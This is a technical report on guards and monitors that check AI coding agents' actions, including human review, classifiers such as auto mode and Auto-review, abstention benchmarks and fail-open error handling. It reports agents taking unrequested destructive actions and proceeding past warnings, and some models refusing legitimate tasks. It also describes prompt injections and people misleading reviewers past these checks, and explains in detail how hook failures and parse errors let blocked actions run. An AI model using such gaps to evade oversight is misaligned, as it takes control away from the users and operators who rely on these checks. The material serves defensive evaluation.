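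Weighting rejections this way can reverse the judgement of a classifier. One existing classifier of handwritten digits looked good on the usual measures, rejecting only 1.82% of untouched images and reaching a robust accuracy of 75.5% against disturbances of up to 0.4. Yet Chen and colleagues found that, for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected some disturbance no larger than 0.02, a twentieth of the limit, so an attacker could make it reject nearly any image with a very small change. With t = 1, each such rejection counts as a loss of 0.95, so the classifier's average loss is at least 0.94 out of 1. Chen and colleagues' own method reduced the total loss on the ten-category photographs by at least 7.3% compared with existing methods.

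The formula doesn't apply directly to guards, because shell commands have no natural measure of distance. Changing one character can turn a harmless deletion into a disastrous one. But a developer can test for the same weakness by making irrelevant changes to harmless actions, such as renaming a file or adding a comment, and counting how many the guard then stops or escalates.

### When the agent itself holds back

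An agent can also decide not to act, for example by asking which branches the user meant before it proposes any deletion. This differs from a guard's abstention, though the two are easy to confuse because neither runs the action. A guard abstains on a proposal that already exists, and a separate rule then determines what happens. When the agent holds back, the guard has no proposal to judge. The agent's restraint helps against overeager actions and honest mistakes, but it does little against prompt injection or misalignment, because in those cases the agent's own judgement is at fault.

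*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this restraint in 17 models with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by one change that gives the agent a reason to stop. In one pair, the user first asks the agent to find the boarding-pass email for a particular booking and save the ticket. The second version leaves out the booking number, and the inbox contains several emails that fit. Other changes remove a necessary tool, make a tool fail, or plant a warning in the data. For tasks that involve changing something, the scoring checks whether the agent took the critical step and whether its final message recognised the problem. A model gets credit for a pair only if it does the first task and holds back on the second, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

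The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models did the task correctly in 80.6% of cases where they should have acted, and held back correctly in 59.1% of cases where they should not have. These models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

In 97 of the pairs, the reason to stop appears only once the agent has started work. Across 1,637 runs of these tasks, Liu and colleagues found:

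| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Handled the case correctly | 62.6% |
| Saw the warning and proceeded | 27.6% |
| Finished without the warning ever appearing | 8.6% |
| Acted before it could have seen the warning | 1.2% |

In about three quarters of the failures, the agent already had the relevant information. Not all of these failures were harmful actions. About half of the benchmark's tasks only ask for a report, and in those tasks "proceeded" means that the agent delivered the report without mentioning the problem. Still, the figures suggest that showing agents more warnings would fix only a minority of the failures.

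A guard might catch some of the rest, but only if its input includes the warning. Claude Code's classifier never receives tool output. This protects it from injected instructions, but it also means the classifier would miss a "do not delete" label in that output unless the user had mentioned it too.

A model can also score well on abstention just by abstaining often. Liu and colleagues separated this tendency from the ability to tell when to abstain using d′, a measure from signal detection theory that compares how often a model abstains when it should with how often it abstains when it shouldn't. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were about equally good at telling the cases apart, with d′ values of 1.78 and 1.73. But Opus correctly abstained in 79% of cases and GPT-5.5 in only 61%, mainly because GPT-5.5 was more inclined to act. GPT-5.5 also completed more of the tasks it should have completed,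 87% against 76%.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes moving part of this decision out of the agent. Its "informed abstention" is a pause that blocks the next tool call, identifies what is missing and leads to a specific next step. If a required detail is missing, the agent asks for it. If it can't confirm the current state of a system, it makes one limited check. If the user hasn't clearly approved a binding step, it asks for approval or hands the decision to a person. A program outside the agent enforces the pause, and a separate language model judges whether the user gave permission. That model sees the conversation but not the agent's reasoning, which should make it harder to subvert both the agent and the judging model at once.

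The evaluation covered seven models on 144 simulated tasks in human resources and server administration. In 120 of the tasks, a necessary detail, confirmation or permission was missing, and in the other 24 nothing was missing. With the checkpoint in place, the system stopped 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous actions, compared with 51% to 80% for the models without it. The system with the checkpoint completed 75% to 92% of the safe actions.

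Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the ceiling near 91% to agents that declined on their own without calling a tool, which left the checkpoint nothing to block. If so, at least some of the remaining 9% or more were refusals rather than harmful actions that got through. The usability figures are rough because each safe task counts for about four percentage points. The best result, 22 of 24, has a 95% interval from about 74% to 98%. The hazards were missing preconditions rather than attacks on the checkpoint, so the test gives little evidence of how the checkpoint would perform against an adversary.

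### Is it better than abstaining at random?

Any monitor can reduce the number of wrong answers by withholding more answers, even if it cannot tell which ones are wrong. If a share e of the answers are wrong and the monitor withholds a share a of them all at random, the share of tasks that end in a wrong answer falls to e(1 − a).

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compares a simple monitor of tool-using agents with withholding answers at random. The monitor withholds the agent's final answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in none of the tools' outputs. It judges answers rather than proposed actions, but the same arithmetic applies to a guard. In 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 33.5% of the answers, and wrong answers fell from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks. Withholding the same number at random would have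 reduced them to 37.1%. About 19 of the 23 percentage points therefore came from abstaining often, and only about 4 from choosing which answers to withhold.

Even those 4 points came from just one of the two rules. When the monitor withheld an answer because of tool errors, the answer would have been wrong 85% of the time. Answers withheld under the rule about numbers would have been wrong only 24% of the time, compared with 55.8% for all answers, partly because the rule mistook list numbering and parts of dates for invented figures.

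The first scoring method was also lenient, since it mostly checked whether an answer shared words with a description of the task. Gurram then rescored 475 of the tasks with a program that checks the agent's tool calls and the values in its answer. By that standard, 100 of the 186 withheld answers would have been wrong, whereas withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones. The number of correct answers fell from 144 without the monitor to 41 with it. Some of this difference is noise, because the two counts come from separate runs, and even identical runs of the model disagree on about 15% of tasks. But the advantage over chance disappeared, and Gurram withdrew an earlier claim that the monitor reduced hallucination in every model that used tools.

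A guard that stopped actions at random would stop hazardous and safe ones equally often. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's tests, GPT-4o with the checkpoint did far better than chance, stopping 90% of the hazardous actions and failing to complete only 8% of the safe ones. With the same policy as a prompt instruction instead of the checkpoint, GPT-4o stopped 83% of the hazardous actions, up from 53% with no policy, but it also failed to complete 23 of the 24 safe tasks.

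## Passing doubtful actions to a person or a second model

The cost rule in the previous section sent a wide range of doubtful actions to a reviewer who was always right, but real reviewers, human or model, make mistakes. Passing an action to a reviewer, called escalation, resolves the doubt only if the reviewer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones better than the guard can. Otherwise the action still gets a verdict, but one no more reliable than the guard's own judgment.

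### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic tested human review before it made auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

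The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, against 89% for auto mode. Anthropic also published how often one stopped a command that the other allowed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column is the most informative for escalation because a guard needs help with the actions it would get wrong. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If a tester had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, the share stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

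The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, a decline known as approval fatigue. Their rate fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because nearly all the prompts are for harmless commands that an attentive person would also approve. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single actions.

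The two rejection rates don't measure the same thing, though people probably do read plans more carefully. In Anthropic's description of the plan dialogue, users reject a plan by choosing "keep planning" and telling the agent what to change. Many of the 39% may just have wanted a better plan.

Other developers have tried asking users for fewer, larger decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes ACE, a design that replaces step-by-step prompts with one decision on an abstract plan, and the coding agent Devin, which asks for approval of the plan and then of the finished code. But a plan may leave out the step that causes the trouble. A user could approve a plan to tidy a repository without learning that the agent will delete branches on the server.

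Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases (some reports fall into both groups) the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a routine command to run a setup script but not what the script would do. Among active users of Claude Code's command-line version, 49.5% had by June 2026 written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

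Anthropic was testing its own product against the alternative it wanted to replace, and the setting was artificial. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have had the opposite effect. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a guard would escalate doubtful ones. The testers also saw the dangerous command among routine prompts. Someone who gets prompts only when a guard is unsure sees far fewer of them and has a reason to suspect each one, so 13.6% may be too low for that case.

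Having a second model review doubtful actions could leave the user with very few prompts. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. When Codex's reviewing agent, Auto-review, answered instead, Trębacz and colleagues counted 7 denials, only 3 of which ended with a question to the user. The snapshot doesn't show whether users make better decisions when they are asked less often.

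Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the work they were doing. The flags could also distort the comparison. For example, if an attempt that auto mode blocks is enough to get a session flagged, the auto mode group would contain more sessions without harm.

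A careful person may still review actions at least as well as a classifier. Anthropic wrote in its engineering account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and the company still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### The cost rule with a reviewer who misses things

Suppose the reviewer stops a share q of harmful actions and never blocks a harmless one. The second assumption favours the reviewer. The invented losses are the same as before: 100 for a harmful action that runs, 1 for a harmless action blocked and 0.2 for a review. If p is the probability that the action is harmful, a review now has an expected loss of 0.2 + (1 − q) × 100p, because the reviewer misses a share 1 − q of harmful actions. For q = 13.6%, this is 0.2 + 86.4p.

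A review is cheaper than allowing the action when

0.2 + 86.4p < 100p, which means p > 1.47%

and cheaper than blocking it when

0.2 + 86.4p < 1 − p, which means p < 0.92%.

No value of p satisfies both conditions, so escalation never has the lowest expected loss. The guard should allow an action when p is below about 1% and block it otherwise, as it would without a reviewer. For comparison, the table also includes a reviewer who catches 89%.

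| Probability of harm (p) | Allow | Block | Reviewer catches 13.6% | Reviewer catches 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.286 | 0.211 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.99 | 1.064 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.9 | 8.84 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.5 | 43.4 | 5.7 |

Even the better reviewer is worth consulting only when p is between about 0.22% and 6.7%. With a perfect reviewer, the upper limit was 80%. The limit is much lower here because this reviewer misses 11% of harmful actions, and when many of the actions are harmful, those misses do far more damage than blocking every action would.

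How good does a reviewer have to be? A review has the most to offer at the point where allowing and blocking cost the same, which is p = B/(H + B) if H is the cost of a miss and B the cost of a false positive. At that point a review with cost r is worthwhile only if

q > r(H + B)/(HB).

With these weights the minimum is 20.2%, so even the testers' 17% at the start of a session falls short. Giving misses more weight hardly changes this, because the minimum never drops below r/B, or 20%. The minimum depends mainly on the weight of a review relative to that of blocking legitimate work. If blocking a harmless action has a weight of 2 instead of 1, the minimum drops to 10.2% and the testers' 17% is enough, though only for a narrow range of actions.

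The relevant q is also the catch rate on the actions that the guard escalates, which may differ from the average. The 5% catch rate on commands that auto mode had missed suggests it could be lower. If fatigue works as it did in the study, a person's q also falls with every unnecessary prompt, making later prompts less useful.

### A second look by the same model

Auto mode's classifier has its own escalation step. According to Anthropic, the first stage answers with a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the model processes the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second answer is final. Most actions clear the first stage, so only a few need the slow, compute-heavy reasoning.

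| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 ordinary calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false positives by a factor of about twenty and more than doubled misses. It reviews only actions that the first stage has flagged, and it can only confirm the block or release the action, so it can't add false positives or catch what the first stage missed.

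If the first stage misses a share m₁ of harmful actions and the second releases a share x of the harmful ones it receives, the overall miss rate is m₁ + (1 − m₁)x. Solving for x shows that the second stage released about 11% of the flagged overeager actions and 4% of the flagged attempts to send data out. It released 95% of the flagged harmless actions, so it distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones quite well.

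The size of the increase in misses is uncertain because it comes from five or six actions. Of the 52 actions, both stages together missed nine and the first stage alone missed between three and four (presumably an average over several runs).

With the invented penalties of 100 and 1, the second stage reduces the total penalty by about 0.08 per harmless call and adds 10.4 per harmful one. It is therefore worthwhile as long as fewer than about 1 in 130 calls are harmful, which is surely true of ordinary coding. It is much less worthwhile in a session that an attacker has taken over, where a large share of the calls may be harmful.

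### Seeing the danger and misreading the consent

In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier failed to block a dangerous action, it had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A stronger model or longer reasoning is therefore a less obvious remedy than it would be if the classifier had overlooked the danger. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

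*Same Operation, Different Permission* isolates this ability by presenting the same operation in four authorisation contexts for each of its fifty scenarios. A guard that reacts only to how dangerous an operation looks would give the same verdict in all four.

The results are much worse when the requests are deliberately vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 prompts for routine operations work that made the general intent clear but left the target, reach or risk open. They judged 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful ones (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 93 of the actions were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't review.

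But the classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review, blocking 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones. On this workload it was no better than blocking at random. Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workload is fundamentally different. Their evaluation also dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has revised auto mode since. Still, vague requests create doubt about consent, so many of the actions a guard most needs to escalate would come from such requests.

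A second reader of the same transcript can't do much to resolve this kind of doubt if the answer isn't there. Only the user knows whether "old branches" included the ones on the server. Asking them is different from the task in the tester study, where people had to recognise danger in a command and were bad at it. The user can easily supply the missing fact if the prompt asks "Do you also want to delete the branches on the shared server?", but a prompt that shows the raw deletion command makes them repeat the classifier's work.

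Auto mode is designed to reduce interruptions. According to Anthropic, it nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although the agent still asks them when the user's instructions explicitly rely on it.

### A second look with new evidence

Other doubts concern what a command will do, and a second check can help if it uses information the first one lacked. Wu and colleagues' Caper system runs each shell command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records the effects. A language model then reads a short report of the changes and checks whether they fit the user's request. The changes stay if the model approves them; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

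They tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. With the same model as approver throughout, they varied what it could read:

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
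| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Adding the dialogue reduces harm, but the approver also blocks more of the safe twins. Adding a prediction of the effects reduces harm further and leaves the share of twins blocked at 61.8%. Only the observed effects bring down both, and they all but eliminate the false positives. (The prediction row has slightly less harm than the last one, but an approver that blocks more than half of all safe commands would be unusable.)

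Wu and colleagues also ran Claude Code's auto mode on these tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna substituted as the classifier model. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of the twins. Replacing the classifier with Caper lowered these figures to 6.9% and 2.0%. These tasks are designed to hide the harm, so they show the benefit at its largest. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, the same replacement reduced the harm rate from 14.8% to 10.0%.

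The approver still has to be competent. With a weaker model as the approver, the observed effects cut the share of twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. An effect that leaves the isolated copy, such as a message to another server, can't be undone, so Caper disables the network during the trial run. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapts to the check. The delay was modest, with a median of 3.2 seconds for the approver's decision and about half a second more for the sandbox when it allowed the command.

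Anthropic has made a similar change on a smaller scale. It says auto mode's classifier now receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and information on whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the machine. In Anthropic's earlier tests, though, adding the agent's own messages and the tools' outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. It missed the fewest when it was shown only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

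### Auto mode and Auto-review on other tests

In its two-week exercise with Anthropic, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared a set of those that got through. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, again mostly by giving it new evidence, in this case more context about the environment it was protecting. Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

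The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and held-out attacks combined. The held-out results are better evidence that the improvement was general, because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them. If the held-out set also started at 12%, its miss rate after the changes would be about 7.8%.

OpenAI's Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting when Trębacz and colleagues published these results in April 2026:

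| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | approved 99.1% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | denied 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections, three categories | denied 99.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections, all categories | denied 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench [Hard] | denied something in 96.1% of runs |

The first row measures agreement with users. Users approve nearly everything, so Auto-review may have been right about some of the 0.9% it denied. In the last row, a run counts as a success if Auto-review would have denied at least one action in it, which is easier than denying a particular one. Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and auto mode missed 17%, but OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real, so the two figures don't show which product is better. More capable models did better at recognising risk and at working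 out what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) independently tested what a guard would allow if an agent proposed it. The researchers took 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle work such as banking and email, and generated tool calls that the tasks didn't need. They weighted each call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a needless but reversible read to 27 for an irreversible payment to a stranger. Auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, allowed 30% of the weighted total. Four research systems allowed between 8% and 13% in their standard configurations.

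Auto mode also refused the fewest calls that a task was entitled to make, at most 2.5%, compared with 5% to 40% for the research systems. It reduced task completion by 3.4 percentage points, while the research systems reduced it by 0 to 46 points. Anthropic built auto mode to stop destructive or external actions, not needless reads, so the 30% isn't a miss rate in the usual sense. But Sharma and colleagues also found that auto mode would have allowed every call needed for 74 of the 581 prompt-injection attacks it faced. In those cases, only the agent's refusal to follow the injected instructions would have protected the user.

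The model's own refusal can stop most prompt injections. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks bypassed, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop and the test provides little evidence of how well it works. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but this result holds only with auto mode on.

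The same test is more informative about Auto-review because the agent Auto-review guarded was easier to redirect. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about two thirds. Anthropic published these figures after OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is also consistent with a true success rate as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence, if all the attempts were independent. If the ten attempts at each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 72 cases, and the limit is about 4%. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how auto mode fares against attacks designed to defeat it. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed a prompt-injection attack that succeeded against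 auto mode in 60% to 80% of runs in small samples, and Anthropic replied that the feature was working as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

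## Timeouts, errors and malformed answers

A guard can only help if the action reaches it and its answer gets back to the harness. The harness may be unable to connect to the guard, time out before the guard answers, or receive an answer it can't read. The checking code may also crash. In any of these cases, the guard fails open if the action runs anyway and fails closed if the harness stops it.

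Developers often send all four failures to the same line of error-handling code, but the failures have different causes and different cures.

When there is no connection to the guard, it has not received the action. The usual cause is an outage, which is unrelated to the particular action and leaves every action undecided until the service returns. Retrying later usually works.

A timeout is harder to interpret, because the harness can't distinguish a slow guard from one that has stopped working. The action may be the cause, since a long script takes longer to check than a short command. In that case a second attempt will probably time out too, unless the guard gets more time. A refusal may also arrive just after the harness has stopped waiting.

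An answer that the harness can't parse may still be a refusal. Suppose the guard is checking a command that deletes branches on a server, and the harness expects the word "allow" or "block". The guard writes that the user never mentioned the branches on the server. A person would read that as a refusal, but if the harness finds neither word and runs the deletion, it reverses the guard's decision.

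A crash usually comes from a bug or a faulty installation. Retrying the same input will often trigger it again, so somebody has to fix the code. A crash can also happen after the monitor has reached a sound verdict, in the code that should pass that verdict on.

### A failed check is not an approval

A developer might reason that most actions are harmless, so an action whose check failed is probably harmless too. That is true, but it was just as true before the check, and the developer added a guard because "probably" wasn't good enough. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, shows how much a failure should change the estimate:

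odds of harm after a failure = odds of harm before × P(failure | harmful) / P(failure | harmless)

Suppose 1% of actions are harmful, and the guard misses 5% of those and blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones. When the guard allows an action, the probability that it is harmful falls from 1% to about 0.05%. An outage affects harmful and harmless actions equally often, so the probability stays at 1%, twenty times as high as after a real approval. If checks fail three times as often on harmful actions as on harmless ones, a failed check raises the probability to about 3%.

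The ratio could also be below 1. But a failure would be as reassuring as this guard's approval only if failures were about twenty times as common among harmless actions as among harmful ones. A developer would need to test many harmful actions to establish that, and the result would not hold against an attacker who can cause failures.

### Documented defaults

The six guards compared below differ widely in what they do after a check fails. The comparison draws on documentation from Microsoft and Anthropic, Cisco's *Fail modes*, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a design record for a policy engine that checks agents' actions.

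| Guard | What happens by default | What an operator can change | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: external threat detection in Copilot Studio | The tool call runs after an error, or after one second without a decision | Administrators can choose to block | Undated preview |
| Microsoft: Azure content filter | The request completes unfiltered, with an error recorded in the result | The application can look for the error | Undated; the sample response is from 2022 |
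| Cisco: DefenseClaw | The action runs, with a warning | Separate settings for lost connections and bad responses | Undated |
| Anthropic: Claude Code hooks | The call goes on to the normal permission checks | An `onFailure` setting can block it, from version 2.1.295 | Undated; covers version 2.1.314 |
| OpenAI: Codex Auto-review | The action does not run | – | Undated; May 2026 or later |
| Microsoft: policy engine | The engine denies the action | – | 10 April 2026 |

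Vendors can change these defaults at any time, and most of the documentation is undated, so anyone who depends on a default should check the current documentation. The date for Codex is an inference from OpenAI's security page, which links to a page on Auto-review. Vaughan reports in *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026) that OpenAI published the Auto-review page on 11 May 2026.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents, lets an organisation connect its own detection service, which receives each proposed tool call with the recent conversation and answers allow or block. The service has one second to answer, which is short if it uses a language model. The approving model in Wu and colleagues' Caper system took a median of 3.2 seconds, so a service of that speed would miss the deadline at least half the time even when working normally. By default, Copilot Studio would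 run every call that missed the deadline. The stricter setting would block those calls, and the organisation would soon notice that its service was too slow.

The Azure filter checks the text going into and out of a model rather than actions. Microsoft gives a sample response from a request that the filter did not process. The response has the usual success code and an ordinary reason for stopping, and only an error message further down shows that no filtering took place. An application that checks only whether the request succeeded will treat unfiltered text as filtered.

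Cisco's DefenseClaw checks agents' actions through a separate program called a gateway. It has separate settings for lost connections and bad responses because Cisco reasons that a restarting gateway should not stop a developer's work, while one that returns bad responses is probably misconfigured. But the setting for lost connections also covers the error codes that a web service typically returns when its own code crashes. If an operator has set only bad responses to block, actions would still run after such a crash. Cisco recommends changing both settings only for regulated systems that several customers share.

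Configuration files may also still contain an older DefenseClaw setting. It defaults to "closed", but the checking scripts ignore it. An operator who finds it could easily conclude that the guard fails closed when it fails open. Cisco's documentation warns about this.

Codex is stricter and blocks the action if it fails to build the reviewer's prompt, run the review or read the answer. It also blocks the action after a timeout, but displays a separate status, "Timed out".

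Failed reviews used to be harder to tell from refusals. Vaughan describes an early case in *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026). An error in a model service on Azure left a Codex review "completed without an assessment payload", meaning it finished without a verdict. OpenAI's developers closed the report in March 2026 after fixing the fault, which came from leftover pieces of the reviewer's reasoning in the response.

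Codex had denied the request, so nothing ran unchecked. Still, a user who sees repeated denials during an outage may decide that the reviewer is too strict and loosen its policy, which would stay loose after the service recovered.

### How Claude Code can lose a hook's denial

A convenient way to add a guard to Claude Code is a hook, a program that a user or organisation sets to run at a fixed point, such as before every tool call. When the hook ends, it returns an exit code to the operating system, as any program does. By convention, 0 means success and 1 is the usual code for failure. Only exit code 2 blocks the call by itself, although a hook can also deny the call by exiting with 0 and printing a structured decision.

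A hook that crashes typically exits with code 1, which does not block the call. According to Anthropic, a hook also fails to block the call if it reaches its time limit (600 seconds for most kinds of hook), prints invalid output, or never starts because of a mistyped path. Claude Code's built-in classifier instead denies an action when it gets no usable answer.

When a hook fails, the normal permission checks still apply, so the call may not run. The user may get a prompt, or the classifier may review the action. But an organisation often adds a hook to block something its other rules allow, and in that case nothing else stops the call if the hook fails.

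The newer `onFailure` setting closes most of this gap. Setting it to "block" blocks the call if the hook crashes, times out or returns invalid output, or if its program is missing. The setting applies to hooks that run a command or contact a web address, and it is off by default.

The default also depends on things that have little to do with security. A guard written as a function inside a developer's own program, using Anthropic's software kit for agents, blocks the call when it times out. On a Windows machine without Git Bash, a program that runs Unix-style commands, some command hooks block the call when they fail, even without the new setting. After the user installs Git for Windows, the same hooks let the call through when they fail.

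Claude Code can fail to apply a hook's denial even with `onFailure` set to "block". It reads a hook's output as a structured decision only if the output contains nothing else. If the user's shell prints a greeting first, Claude Code treats the whole output as plain text, which does not count as a failure. By these rules, the call goes ahead even though the hook ran correctly and denied it. A hook that signals its denial with exit code 2 avoids the problem.

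### Errors that become approvals

In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (October 2026), Weng, Wang and colleagues examined how often open-source agents mishandle a model's replies. They studied 40 popular systems, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, with 13.4 million lines of code in total. They found 496 places where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply.

A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so the researchers needed an independent account of which checks each call should have. They used four AI agents with access to different material. The first described the purpose of the call but not how the code carried it out. The second saw only that description and derived the checks the call needed. The third saw only the code and listed the checks it contained, and the fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers then made 17,428 judgements on the agents'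 work, reviewing most steps in full and sampling the two largest.

Of the 2,699 checks that the second agent considered necessary, 63% were missing or inadequate. In 130 cases the code permitted what the check required it to forbid, which Weng and colleagues call a conflicting verdict. Fail-open handling accounted for 57 of these cases, or 44%. Overall, it accounted for 146 gaps, in 30 of the 40 systems.

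These figures do not measure how many guards let actions through. The study counts handling as fail-open when code replaces an invalid reply with a default or passes a failure on as a normal result. Many of the 496 calls are for other tasks, such as writing reports or choosing tools. The default may also be the cautious option. In one of the study's examples, the assistant JARVIS makes no tool call unless the model's reply contains "yes", which in a guard would be failing closed.

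STORM, a system that researches and writes articles, has a guard-like check that asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests "Yes." or "No." The code looks only for a reply that starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the model answers with a lowercase "no" or declines to answer. If the request fails with an error, however, the code rejects the topic. The developers seem to have considered crashes but not answers in an unexpected form.

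Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional component that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model can answer allow, deny or ask the user. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the code returns "allow". Five of the function's six possible outcomes allow the call, and only a readable reply can stop it.

Two components later in the chain are stricter, and each blocks the call if a checker reports an error. They would have stopped these calls, but the error never reaches them because the first component has already converted it into an ordinary approval. Adding a third strict component after them would change nothing. When several components handle a call in sequence, the first one to handle the error determines the default.

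Weng and colleagues do not report whether Google has fixed the flaw. They sent maintainers the 38 weaknesses they had triggered in tests, with patches, but don't say whether the flaw in the Gemini CLI component was among them. The flaw affects only users who switch the component on, but they are presumably the ones who care most about enforcing a policy.

### How much harm the gaps can cause

To find which gaps matter in practice, Weng and colleagues followed all 1,697 through the code and judged 290 technically exploitable. For 114 of these, adding the missing check would break or narrow the path from a bad reply to a harmful effect. The 114 gaps amounted to 60 separate weaknesses, two of which needed no model to trigger. The researchers ran trigger tests on the other 58 with a DeepSeek model, trying up to ten variations for each and repeating any success five times.

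Of the 60 weaknesses, 38 triggered. A small change to the code stopped the original problem in all 38 cases, and in 23 of them it left no variant or parallel route open. For most of the other 22, the model or the service running it had declined to produce the harmful reply. That protection could disappear if a developer switched models.

Only one of the 146 fail-open gaps was among the 114, compared with 23 of the 138 places where a program ran an action without validating it. This is evidence that fail-open handling is rarely what makes an agent exploitable, at least for an attacker who can only influence what a model reads.

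The test was a poor measure of what happens during failures, though. The researchers excluded faults in parsing or retry code that all of a program's outputs share. They also excluded features that are off by default, which would seem to rule out the Gemini CLI component. A bad reply counted only if it came from an attacker's text or a model's mistake. That leaves out outages, even though a harmful action that arrives during an outage still runs if the guard fails open.

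The study also describes failures in which a verdict was given but had no effect. In Skyvern, a browser agent, the policy engine denied a click in every test run, but the code that carried out the click never read the decision. Nothing crashed or timed out, so there was no error to trigger a default. In CodeWhale, a coding agent, a model's refusal contained the marker that the program uses to recognise code, so the program ran two fragments of the refusal as code.

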